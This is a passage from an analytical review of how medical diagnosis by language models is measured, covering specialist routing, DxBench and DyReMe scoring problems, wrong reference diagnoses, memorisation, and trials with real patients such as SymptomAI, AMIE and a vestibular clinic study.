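Sending a patient to the right department helps only if the specialist there diagnoses better than a generalist. Wang and colleagues tested this with their multi-specialist system on MuZhi-4. They turned copies of Baichuan2 into specialists by giving each the name and typical symptoms of one disease, taken from US National Institutes of Health pages. Each specialist assigned a probability to every candidate disease, and a small trained network combined these probabilities.

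The language model stays unchanged. For n diseases, the combining network has 3n⁴ + n³ parameters, which is 832 for the four diseases in MuZhi-4, and training it took about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues also gave the specialists the wrong knowledge, either by swapping the symptom descriptions among the four diseases or by replacing them with accurate descriptions of diseases outside the test. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses from explicit symptoms.

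| Knowledge given to the specialists | Single specialist | Combined specialists |
|---|---|---|
| None (the language model alone) | 63.2 | – |
| The matching disease | 67.6 | 77.3 |
| Another of the four diseases | 64.1 | 71.8 |
| A disease outside the test | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Compared with the model without specialist knowledge, the best single specialist diagnosed about six more children correctly, and a specialist in an irrelevant disease diagnosed about seven fewer. The 67.6% is slightly inflated because it is the result of whichever specialist did best.

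The 77.3% is weaker evidence for consulting specialists than it appears, because about half of the 14-point gain over the model alone could come from training the combining network on MuZhi cases. The network could learn from those cases how common each disease was and how to correct the language model's habitual mistakes. Even specialists in irrelevant diseases reached 70.2% when combined, seven points more than the model alone. Wang and colleagues did not train the network on copies of the model without added knowledge, which would have measured this effect directly.

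Each specialist was also much better than the others at recognising patients with its own disease. This could reflect expertise or a bias towards diagnosing that disease, since a specialist that diagnosed bronchitis in every child would also recognise every case of it. The combining network can correct such a bias because it uses all four specialists' outputs, but this correction is lost when a patient is sent to only one specialist.

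Giving a model the role of a specialist, without extra knowledge, seems to help little. Qian and colleagues compared models given the role of a general assistant with models given the role of a medical expert on five benchmarks, including DxBench. The expert roles greatly increased the amount of text the models processed but did not reliably improve accuracy.

### When routing first loses to direct diagnosis

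Suppose a system first chooses a department and then diagnoses there. If r is the probability of choosing the right department, a the accuracy after a right choice and b the accuracy after a wrong one, then

overall accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · b

If a system that skips the department has accuracy c, routing is better when

r > (c − b) / (a − b)

provided that a is greater than b. Wang and colleagues' results can serve as rough values, although MuZhi-4 covers only one department. With a = 67.6%, b = 58.5% and c = 63.2%, routing is better if it is right more than 52% of the time.

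This assumes that a specialist can still recognise a disease from another field. Under strict routing, each department may name only its own diseases, so b is zero and the required routing accuracy rises to 63.2/67.6, or 93%.

| Right department | Flexible routing | Strict routing | Direct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62.1% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| 74.2% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 63.2% |
| 89.6% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
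| 95% | 67.1% | 64.2% | 63.2% |

The two middle rows use routing results from *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* (2025). Its system chose the wrong main department in 10.4% of cases, and the wrong subspecialty within the right main department in another 15.4%. It often confused internal medicine and surgery, in both directions, which is the mistake that would matter most for the patient with possible cholangitis.

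Strict routing shortens the list of diseases, which makes the right one easier to pick, an advantage the table leaves out. If direct diagnosis is right 60% of the time and diagnosis within the right department is right 75% of the time, routing must be right 80% of the time for the two approaches to be equally accurate. In *CP-Env* (2025), all nine models scored above 0.90 at choosing among 24 departments, which would be enough for strict routing to do better. With a routing accuracy of 74.2%, strict routing would give the right diagnosis about 56% of the time, and direct diagnosis would be better.

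Considering several departments is a compromise between strict routing and no routing. The Xinhua Hospital system ranked the recorded department first for 75.8% of shortened records and in its top three for 89.5%. If diagnosis without routing were 60% accurate, a system that considered only the first-choice department would need about 79% accuracy within the right department to beat it. A system that considered the diseases of all three departments would need only about 67%, though the longer list would make each diagnosis harder.

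Many newer systems allow for routing errors. The triage model in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) can recruit up to five specialists. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) lets specialists abstain on diseases outside their field and uses a fallback when many abstain. In *MMedAgent-RL* (2025), a final model learns when to overrule the specialists.

*MDIA* (2026) routes only some patients to specialist models. Its developers found that having a model for each of 28 specialties did not work best, contrary to their expectation, and started with gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology. Adding cardiology or paediatrics brought diminishing returns. This fits the formula, since a specialist model is worth the risk of a wrong route only where it does much better than the general model.

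Strict routing is especially risky for diseases that affect several organs. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the predicted disease belonged to the right specialty in 70.4% of cases. In some of the errors, the system named a disease of one organ when the patient had an underlying disease of the whole body. A patient whose joint pain comes from such a disease might be sent to orthopaedics, whose list of diagnoses doesn't include the right one.

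A question that states the correct department inflates the score because it sets r to 1 in the formula. A model might score 75% on the benchmark but 56% in a clinic where it has to choose the department first. The actual drop would probably be somewhat smaller, because the patients it routes correctly are likely to be easier to diagnose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting routing errors and diagnosis errors separately, which would reveal this gap.

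### How to test whether the department gives the answer away

No published test seems to remove or falsify the department in DxBench questions. Wang and colleagues came closest when they swapped the descriptions, but this changed the specialists' knowledge and not the patient's information.

*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency diagnoses, offers a method to copy. It removed one type of information at a time from 2,000 hospital cases and ran the same model again. Without X-rays and other imaging reports, for example, the F1 score for fractures fell by 0.37. A similar experiment on DxBench could give a model the same 1,148 cases in five versions:

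| Version | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Symptoms only | Accuracy without the department |
| Symptoms and the DxBench department | The total effect of the label |
| Symptoms and the department of a wrong option | Whether the model follows the label against the symptoms |
| Department only | How often the label gives the answer away |
| Symptoms and a department that a nurse chose from the opening message | The benefit of a department known before the diagnosis |

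If the DxBench department raised accuracy by ten points and the nurse's choice raised it by two, most of the ten-point gain would come from leakage. The nurse should read the patient's original message, because the symptom record leaves out details such as age.

The researchers should also analyse the questions separately by how many of the three options belong to the named department. When all three do, the label cannot eliminate any, so an improvement on those questions would suggest that the department helps the model interpret the symptoms. If accuracy improved only where the label ruled out an option, elimination would be the more likely explanation.

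DxBench has enough cases to measure how adding the department affects accuracy. If adding it changed whether the model was right in 10% of the cases, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be just under two percentage points. The results would apply only to the tested model, because removing information measures how much a fixed model relies on it, as *EarlyDx* cautions about its own experiment. A model trained without departments might learn to make better use of the symptoms.

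The version with a false department comes closest to testing a real risk. In China, where patients can book specialists directly, the reflux patient might choose cardiology because his chest burns. A model that has learned from benchmark questions that the stated department is always right could then diagnose angina, even though he told the doctor that climbing stairs doesn't bring on the pain.

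## What do the benchmark scores measure?

DxBench scores are close together. When Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, GPT-4 diagnosed 60.1% of cases correctly from the explicit symptoms alone. In 2026 Qian and colleagues, who built the MedMASLab platform, measured 62.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters. Ten systems in which several copies of that model work together scored between 61.5% and 65.2%.

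*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on DxBench before rewriting its cases into a harder test called DyReMe. On the original cases, GPT-5 scored 71.7 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 67.1. Only six points separated the best of the eleven models from the worst. A model that runs on a single graphics card is unlikely to diagnose almost as well as GPT-5, so the benchmark may understate the difference between them.

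### Why the scores do not form one series

The three teams used the same cases but gave the models different tasks.

| | 2024 test | MedMASLab | DyReMe team, original cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives | Explicit symptoms | Explicit and implicit symptoms, and a department | Symptoms rewritten as a patient's question |
| It answers with | One of three diseases | One of three diseases | A ranked list, without options |
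| The score is | Accuracy | Accuracy | Average of top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy |
| Example | GPT-4: 60.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 62.9 | GPT-5: 71.7 |

The small model's 2.8-point lead over GPT-4 doesn't show that it diagnoses better, because it had more symptoms to work with and the department may have revealed some answers.

The DyReMe average is harder to interpret because it is the mean of top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy. Since top-3 and top-5 accuracy cannot exceed 100%, GPT-5's first answer could have been right in anywhere from 15% to 72% of cases. The average also narrows the gaps between models. A model that leads another by 15 points at top-1, 3 at top-3 and 0 at top-5 leads by only 6 points in the average.

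DDXPlus, the set of synthetic patients, shows how much the set-up can affect scores. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 81.1 on a Chinese translation and 85.1 on the English original. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), which used another procedure, reported 91.6% for the same model.

The newest general models seem to have no published DxBench scores, but they differ widely on other tests. On the DDx-advanced task in *MedBench v5* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max scored 45.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 29.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 21.3 (DDx usually stands for differential diagnosis). All the scores are multiples of two-thirds of a point, which suggests about 150 cases and a margin of error of seven or eight points on each score. The 24-point gap between Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance.

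### How the marking rule changes the score

A language model usually answers in sentences, and someone has to decide whether the answer matches the reference. Qian and colleagues compared five ways of doing this:

- A larger language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference.
- A language model extracts the letter of the chosen option, and a program compares it with the key.
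- A program searches the text for common answer formats, such as a letter in brackets.
- A program takes the first letter from A to E that it finds.
- The whole answer must be identical to the key.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, a multi-agent system called MDTeamGPT ranked first with 79.4% under the judge and last with 0.4% under the format search. On the harder MedXpertQA, three other systems scored close to zero when a model extracted the letter but above 20% with the format search. MDTeamGPT showed the opposite pattern, scoring 22.2% when a model extracted the letter and 2.9% with the format search. Nearly every system scored about zero when the answer had to be identical to the key.

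According to Qian and colleagues, long discussions between copies of the model cause the final answer to depart from the required format. Small models also make formatting errors during a discussion. Reconcile, a system that counts votes by reading each copy's answer, had formatting errors in 84% of PubMedQA cases with a 3-billion-parameter model and in none with the 7-billion-parameter version. A low score can therefore mean that a program failed to read a correct diagnosis.

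Qian and colleagues used the judge for their main results, including those on DxBench. This is fairer to wordy systems, but the judge is a Qwen model, like most of the models it marked, and could favour answers in a familiar style. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as judge in the DyReMe work, DeepSeek-V3's score on DxBench fell from 70.5 to 63.7, and GPT-4o's fell from 70.2 to 63.5. Each fall is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models.

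Small leads on DxBench mean little. In MedMASLab, a system called MedAgents scored highest on DxBench, 2.3 points or about 26 cases ahead of the single model. Qian and colleagues write that DxBench is one of only two of their benchmarks where changing the underlying model did not reorder the systems much. MedAgents did stay first when they switched from Qwen to LLaVA, an older model, but the single model rose from ninth to fourth and a system called MDAgents fell from third to eighth.

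The 2024 scores also varied from run to run. Chen and colleagues repeated the interactive test five times, and the average scores of GPT-4 and DiagnosisGPT were only 2.0 points apart, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.8 points respectively.

### Wrong reference diagnoses

The reference diagnosis in DxBench comes from an online doctor who could not examine the patient. If that doctor was wrong, a model that identifies the true disease is marked wrong.

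Suppose that a share e of the reference diagnoses is wrong, and that in each of these cases the true disease is one of the other two options. If a model finds the true disease with probability a, and otherwise picks either of the remaining options equally often, its expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) · e/2

| Wrong references | Perfect diagnostician | Model that is right 80% of the time | Model that is right 60% of the time |
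|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% | 52% |
| 35% | 65% | 56% | 46% |

Wrong references lower the ceiling on scores and narrow the gaps between models. If 20% of the references are wrong, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. The ceiling is somewhat higher if the true disease is missing from the options, because a perfect diagnostician then has to guess and will match the reference a third of the time. With 20% of references wrong in this way, the ceiling would be about 87%.

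Nobody has published the error rate for DxBench, but an audit of another medical benchmark shows how much wrong answers in a test can distort measured accuracy. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical scores from patient data. They concluded that at least 27% of its test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute, and that the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. Those answers came partly from a language model, however, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how often doctors who diagnose online are wrong.

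Researchers could measure the doctors' error rate with actors. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten people to present fixed cases of hives and childhood diarrhoea to Chinese online doctors in 594 consultations. The researchers knew the right diagnosis because they had chosen the illness. *Investigating the relationship between consultation length and quality of tele-dermatology E-consults* uses the same method, with hives, to test doctors at public hospitals in Beijing and Hangzhou. A similar study on haodf.com, where the DxBench conversations took place, would estimate the error rate directly, but only for illnesses that an actor can present in writing.

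Wrong references alone probably don't explain scores around 65%. Under the assumptions in the table, more than a third of the references would have to be wrong for a perfect diagnostician to score that low. GPT-5's average of 71.7 also implies a top-5 accuracy of at least 71.7%, so most of the references were plausible enough to appear in its top five answers.

But a plausible diagnosis can still be wrong, and a model may get credit for repeating the doctor's mistake. Suppose the man with the burning chest has a stomach ulcer, but his messages point to reflux, so the online doctor and the model both choose reflux. The benchmark counts the model's answer as correct. The score therefore measures how often a model agrees with the online doctor, which is the same as diagnostic accuracy only where the doctor was right.

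### Records that fit several diseases

Even if the reference diagnoses are correct, a record may contain too little information to identify the disease, which limits a model's accuracy however much medicine it knows. If p is the probability of the most likely disease given the record, the best possible accuracy is the average of p over all cases. Suppose each case has three options, and half the records clearly identify one while the other half fit all three equally well. The best possible accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 67%.

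In one such case, demonstrated by Chen and colleagues, a user tells DiagnosisGPT about an inflamed lump and a fever. The model assigns a confidence of 0.4 to a breast infection, 0.3 to an inflammation of the lymph nodes and 0.3 to a rare fungal infection. Its output includes the facts that the breast infection mainly affects breastfeeding women and that the patient's age and sex are missing. But its next question is about a headache, which does little to distinguish between the three diagnoses.

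DiagnosisGPT was also uncertain on DxBench as a whole. Its average entropy was 1.47 bits in the first round of questioning and 1.37 in the fifth. Three equally likely diseases would give 1.58 bits, so even after all its questions the model was about as uncertain as if 2.6 equally likely diseases remained. This probably overstates how ambiguous the records are. On full records, the model was over 90% accurate when its confidence exceeded 0.55, which suggests that its confidence was often too low.

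The 90% figure suggests a mixture of clear and unclear cases. In a hypothetical test where half the cases were above the threshold, a model that scored 90% on those and 40% on the rest would have an overall accuracy of 65%. Such a model would be reliable on some cases and barely better than guessing on others.

Similar scores from several models don't show that the models used all the information in a text. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) compared a specially trained system with general language models on patients' own accounts of their illness. In one disease category, Gemini's first answer was right in 57.7% of cases, DeepSeek's in 58.1% and the trained system's in 67.6%. Some of the trained system's lead may come from learning how common each disease was in the dataset, and the rest may come from evidence that both general models did not use.

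Other benchmarks screen out ambiguous cases. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected case reports from ten leading medical journals and had language models check that each contained enough evidence for the diagnosis. It dropped a case if eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1 did not converge on a relevant diagnosis, or if physicians found the information incomplete or ambiguous. DxBench's manual check concerned the extracted symptoms, so a record can pass it and still fit two of the three options.

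### What the three options add

Random guessing would score 33% on DxBench. If a model identifies the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. GPT-4's 60.1% would then mean it identified the answer in 40% of cases. Mixtral's 42.1%, the lowest score in the 2024 test, would mean 13%. This correction widens the gap between them from 18 points to 27, because guessing adds more to the weaker model's score.

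DiagnosisGPT provides a check on this reasoning, since Chen and colleagues also let it choose from 9,604 diseases. Without asking questions, it was right in 34.7% of cases. If it knew those answers and guessed among three options in the remaining 65.3%, it would score

34.7% + 65.3%/3 = 56.5%

Its actual score with three options was 56.9%. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is rarely true of real models. But the formula also comes close when DiagnosisGPT could ask questions, giving 62.8% from the open-ended score of 44.2%, against an actual score of 64.5%. Much of the difference between the two tests therefore seems to come from having only three answers to choose from.

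DiagnosisArena shows the same effect on harder cases. OpenAI's o1 diagnosed 31.1% of them correctly in its own words and 61.9% when given answer options. Models also differed more without options, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 51.1% and DeepSeek-R1 17.8%. These scores are low partly because Zhu and colleagues removed every case that any of three weaker models could solve.

The wrong options also make the DxBench scores harder to interpret. DiagnosisGPT's own search program chose them by matching symptoms, so a wrong option can resemble the record more closely than the reference diagnosis does, especially when the patient has an unusual form of the disease. This makes the test harder because simple symptom matching succeeds less often. The options may also overlap. If the reference were "rhinitis" and a wrong option were "allergic rhinitis", a doctor could defend either answer.

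DiagnosisGPT may have benefited, because it was trained to diagnose by comparing small groups of similar diseases. It still scored 3.2 points below GPT-4 when neither could ask questions, so any advantage was limited. It has done less well on tests that other teams designed. In *MedKGI* (2025), a smaller version of DiagnosisGPT scored 56.6% and 28.5% on two consultation tests based on exam questions, while the paper's own system scored 69.8% and 68.2% with a model of similar size. The smaller version's size may explain part of its poor result, since the version in the DxBench work was about five times larger.

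### Could the models have seen the answers?

The conversations behind DxBench have been public since 2020, and most of the tested models were trained on text collected later. A model might have memorized a conversation and its diagnosis, which would raise its score without any medical reasoning.

Memorisation cannot explain why the scores are low, and it poorly explains why they are close. Larger models usually memorise more of their training text, so memorisation should widen GPT-5's lead over a 7-billion-parameter model. The records are also hard to recall because GPT-4 replaced each conversation with a few medical terms.

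Rewording the questions is a rough test of memorisation, because a model that depends on remembered wording should then do worse. Zhang and colleagues reworded cases from DxBench, Dxy and DDXPlus using an existing method called Self-Evolving, and scores changed by between −1% and +4%. Memorised wording therefore seems to matter little, although a model that remembered which diagnosis went with a set of symptoms could still benefit from that memory.

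The result on Dxy, which has been public since 2019, is more suspicious. GPT-5 scored 72.8 and came ninth of the eleven models tested, behind Qwen2.5-7B with 77.7. The small model may have been trained on the data, but with only 104 cases the difference could easily be chance.

A better way to test whether a model saw the cases in training is to compare its accuracy on cases from before and after the end of its training data. Zhu and colleagues did this for DiagnosisArena and found no significant difference. The same comparison is impossible on DxBench because its conversations all date from 2020 or earlier. To make it, researchers would have to build new records from recent consultations.

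### DyReMe's harder cases

Zhang and colleagues designed DyReMe partly to avoid memorised answers, and partly because real patients describe their illnesses less clearly than benchmark records do. GPT-4.1 turns each old case into a new question in five steps:

1. It finds a disease that resembles the reference diagnosis, using a web search and a medical encyclopaedia.
2. It adds one of four traps: a wrong self-diagnosis, an irrelevant medical history, distracting details about the patient's surroundings, or an emphasis on minor symptoms.
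3. It rewrites the question in the style of a particular kind of patient, for example one with little medical knowledge who expresses things vaguely.
4. It inserts a false health claim.
5. It checks the result for logic, accurate symptoms and difficulty, and revises it if necessary.

The third step uses only a person's way of speaking and leaves out facts such as occupation, because a job such as mining would hint at a lung disease caused by dust.

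The table compares selected models on the original cases and on DyReMe's versions. The original cases come from DxBench, Dxy and DDXPlus, with about three-quarters from DxBench. Each score is the average of top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy.

| Model | Original cases | DyReMe | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 6.1 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 7.7 | 11% |
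| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 64.7 | 7.8 | 11% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.6 | 63.0 | 7.6 | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7 | 63.9 | 5.8 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 62.4 | 5.4 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 57.9 | 10.0 | 15% |

The published average for Qwen3-32B on the original cases, 73.6, does not match its separate scores, so the table gives the recalculated figure.

GPT-5's lead over Qwen2.5-7B grew from 5.9 points to 9.8, so the original cases had understated the gap. The test became noticeably easier when Zhang and colleagues removed the traps, which suggests that misleading content caused much of the loss. In one case, a patient with iron deficiency suggested a different kind of anaemia. GPT-4o gave the right diagnosis, but WiNGPT2-9B, a small medical model, accepted the patient's suggestion.

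Top-1 accuracy on such cases can be much lower than the averages in the table. In a separate experiment, two other models rewrote the DxBench cases, and DeepSeek-V3's first diagnosis was right for only 26% to 29% of the rewritten cases. Zhang and colleagues also made four versions of each of 800 DxBench cases and ran twelve models on them. The models left 20% to 40% of the false health claims uncorrected and often changed their diagnosis between versions of the same case.

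DyReMe inherits some of DxBench's problems. The rewritten question keeps the old reference diagnosis, so if the online doctor was wrong, the new answer key is too. Rewriting can also change the evidence. In the paper's main example, the reference is phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, and the original symptoms are high blood pressure and headache. Those symptoms have many causes that are more common. The trap is a self-diagnosis of adrenal adenoma, another tumour of the same gland, but the rewritten patient reports "a bump on my kidney", so a model that investigates the kidney is responding sensibly to what the patient wrote.

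The checks on question quality were small. Three medical doctoral students rated 30 DyReMe questions for clinical realism at an average of 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for a different set of 30 original questions. The students disagreed about the DyReMe questions. One gave almost all of them a 4 or 5, while another averaged about 3.

GPT-4.1 also marked the answers to the questions it had written. Zhang and colleagues state in their limitations that they used different models for writing and marking, but their appendix names GPT-4.1 for both. The main finding held when they used GPT-5 to mark three of the models again, as all three still lost 11% to 12%.

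Zhang and colleagues describe the false health claims as a stress test that doesn't represent what patients usually write. The traps are also unrepresentative, because every DyReMe question contains one and many real messages do not. If one patient in five wrote a message with a trap and the rest wrote messages like the original cases, Qwen2.5-7B would score about 66, which is two points below its score on the original cases instead of ten.

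## How reliable are the diagnoses when the patients are real?

Until recently there was little evidence either way. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies that compared language models with clinicians, mostly using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The best model's first diagnosis was correct in 25% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the study. None of the studies used a model to diagnose patients in real time, and 20 had a high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known. Since then, several teams have tested models on people with current symptoms.

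### SymptomAI and everyday complaints

The largest of these tests is *SymptomAI*, from Google. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States described their symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and meant to end each conversation with a list of possible diagnoses. The app then asked users whether a health professional had given them a diagnosis, and repeated the question two weeks later to those who had not yet seen one. The 1,228 usable answers serve as the reference diagnoses.

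The team also ran Gemini on two sets of written cases and on a survey of 1,509 people who had recently received a diagnosis.

| Test set | Cases | Average length in words | Source of the diagnosis | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cases for testing symptom checkers | 50 | 78 | Case writer | 91.5% |
| Published hard cases | 301 | 1,043 | Case report | 81.6% |
| Survey answers | 1,509 | 422 | Patient's report of a clinician's diagnosis | 77.7% |
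| Conversations with the chatbot | 1,228 | 748 | Patient's report of a clinician's diagnosis | 72.6% |

One passage in the paper swaps the last two percentages, but its tables agree on this order.

Patients' own wording may not explain all of the 19-point drop from the first row to the last, because the sets differ in many other ways. Someone who writes a test case knows the disease and includes the symptoms that point to it, which is probably why 78 words were enough for a diagnosis. The published cases involve diseases that are much harder to diagnose, but they also come with a detailed account of the investigation.

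The survey respondents already knew their diagnosis when they described an illness from the previous three months, so they may have emphasised the symptoms their doctor had treated as important. They also had a different mix of illnesses from the Fitbit users. Some of the Fitbit users wrote to the chatbot before they had seen a doctor, perhaps too early for the typical symptoms to appear.

The 72.6% could be too low, because patients sometimes misremembered a diagnosis or the clinician was wrong, and the chatbot will then have lost credit for some correct answers. It could also be too high, because the team kept only conversations in which the user had typed at least ten words and a Gemini model judged a diagnosis possible. Another Gemini model marked the answers, and it tended to accept matches that clinicians rejected. The chatbot's first diagnosis was right in only 43.2% of the conversations.

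Patients may offer little information. In one conversation that the clinicians rated as poor, the user typed "Fatigue", then "Headache", and then added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The chatbot listed broad groups of causes, including thyroid disorders, and recommended sleep and exercise. The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. A written case of Hashimoto's would probably have included weight gain or feeling cold.

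### Questions help real patients too

SymptomAI also offers the best evidence from real patients that a model should ask questions. The team randomly assigned users to five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four had instructions to interview the user first. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn in training and reached a combined top-5 accuracy of 77.5%. The two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

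The paper reports an average advantage of 27.57% for interviewing. The user-led version was therefore right in about 59% of cases if that figure is relative, or about 47% if it means percentage points. Some user-led conversations ended without a list of diagnoses, so part of the gap may come from missing answers rather than missing symptoms.

The team then compared the chatbot with three experienced family doctors on 517 conversations. Two doctors read each conversation, with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and wrote five diagnoses of their own. The third judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. When only one of a chatbot list and a doctor's list contained the reference diagnosis, it was the chatbot's about 72% of the time. The chatbot's lead came from conversations where the doctors were unsure, and it did about as well as they did when they were confident.

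This comparison favours the chatbot, because the doctors had to work from its questions and couldn't ask their own or look anything up. Physicians did better when they ran the consultation themselves. In 120 telehealth encounters arranged for *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), evaluators scored primary care physicians at 84% for differential diagnosis and an AI system at 73%. With 30 encounters per group, the margins of error overlap. Taking a thorough medical history was one of the AI system's weakest points.

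When the SymptomAI team gave the same conversations with Fitbit users to later Gemini models, accuracy rose only slightly. This suggests that the conversations often lacked the necessary information, though a newer model might have asked better questions if it had conducted them.

### Dizzy patients in five Chinese hospitals

*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on a narrower problem, diagnosing patients with vertigo or dizziness. In spring 2025, 176 outpatients at five hospitals answered a median of 12 questions from the model in nine minutes. A nurse read the questions aloud and typed in the answers. The model received no examination findings or test results. The reference was the final diagnosis by a specialist, who used examinations and tests but did not see the model's answer.

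The model agreed with the specialist in 140 of the 176 cases, or 79.5%.

| Condition | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief spinning when the head moves) | 44 | 98% |
| Ménière disease (attacks of vertigo with hearing loss or ringing) | 30 | 90% |
| Vestibular migraine | 45 | 71% |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a chronic unsteadiness) | 28 | 68% |

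This is a strong result for a model that had only the patient's account. A program that always answered "vestibular migraine" would have been right for 26% of the patients. But the clinic had already narrowed the problem to dizziness, and four conditions accounted for more than four-fifths of the patients. The model did best on diseases that can be identified by their trigger and worst on those diagnosed from a long and overlapping history.

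The reference diagnoses are also less certain for those harder conditions. Another specialist reviewed the full records of 40 patients and agreed with the original diagnosis in all ten cases of positional vertigo, but in only seven of ten cases of vestibular migraine. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable diagnoses.

The 79.5% agreement leaves out 14 patients whose specialist reached only a probable diagnosis or none. The model, which had instructions to finish with a definite conclusion, gave all 14 a definite diagnosis. If those answers counted as errors, agreement would fall to 74%.

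In a separate test, the team gave ten models 227 completed questionnaires, some from real patients and some invented by specialists. The two best models diagnosed 69.6% correctly, while the majority vote of five specialists was correct for 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models generally did better on the invented histories than on the real ones. All the histories used the same form, so invented patients seem easier to diagnose for reasons other than format.

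### A primary care clinic in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that had previously done well with trained actors playing patients. Before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic, patients chatted with AMIE, which took their history and suggested diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians established the final diagnosis from each patient's records.

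AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 56% of the 98 patients in the analysis. The right diagnosis was among its first three for 75% and among its first seven for 90%. Answers that were very close but not exact counted as right. With so few patients, the margin of error on the 56% is about ten points.

A first answer that is right 56% of the time may not be poor for primary care. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians matched the reference diagnosis in only 57.0% of cases, although an AI system called Doctorina matched it in 82.0%.

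AMIE could also have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. The clinic's physicians received its conversation and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. In 57% of surveys from physicians who had been able to read this material, the respondent thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The three physicians who reviewed the records did not see AMIE's output, but they relied on notes by colleagues who may have read it. AMIE tended to be more accurate for the 52 of 98 patients whose diagnosis was not confirmed by a diagnostic test. That would fit such an influence, but these patients' illnesses may instead have been easier to recognise.

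Other physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinic's physicians without knowing which were which. The ratings didn't differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the raters judged the clinic physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinic's physicians had met the patient and could use AMIE's list, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without the list.

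### Virtual urgent care

An earlier study, *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), covered video appointments for common complaints such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. Its system questioned the patient before the appointment and suggested diagnoses and treatments to the physician. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the system combined conventional machine learning with rules, so its results are weak evidence about language models.

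HealthDay reports that the system's initial recommendations matched the physician's final ones in 56.8% of 461 visits. Reviewers rated the system's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The analysis included only visits where the system was confident enough and the records were complete, which probably removed many of its weaker answers. K Health, the system's vendor, funded the study. A senior author told ConsultantLive that it was unclear whether the physicians had scrolled down far enough to see the management advice.

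Physicians' ratings are also an unreliable standard. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physician raters found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had an AI assistant. But when two physicians judged whether the same case contained an error, their agreement was low (kappa 0.26), so a reference based on one physician's opinion would often have changed with a different physician.

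### What people take away from the conversation

A model's correct diagnosis is useful only if the patient notices it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The participants, who were not ill, each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

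The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others supplied the list of relevant conditions.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts. In conversation with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

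So accuracy fell by about 26 points before the model answered, and by at least another 34 between its answer and the participant's conclusion. Diagnostic benchmarks can measure the first loss if they use realistic conversations, but not the second, because they score only the model's answer. The accuracy figures for SymptomAI and AMIE also don't show whether patients understood which diagnosis was likely.

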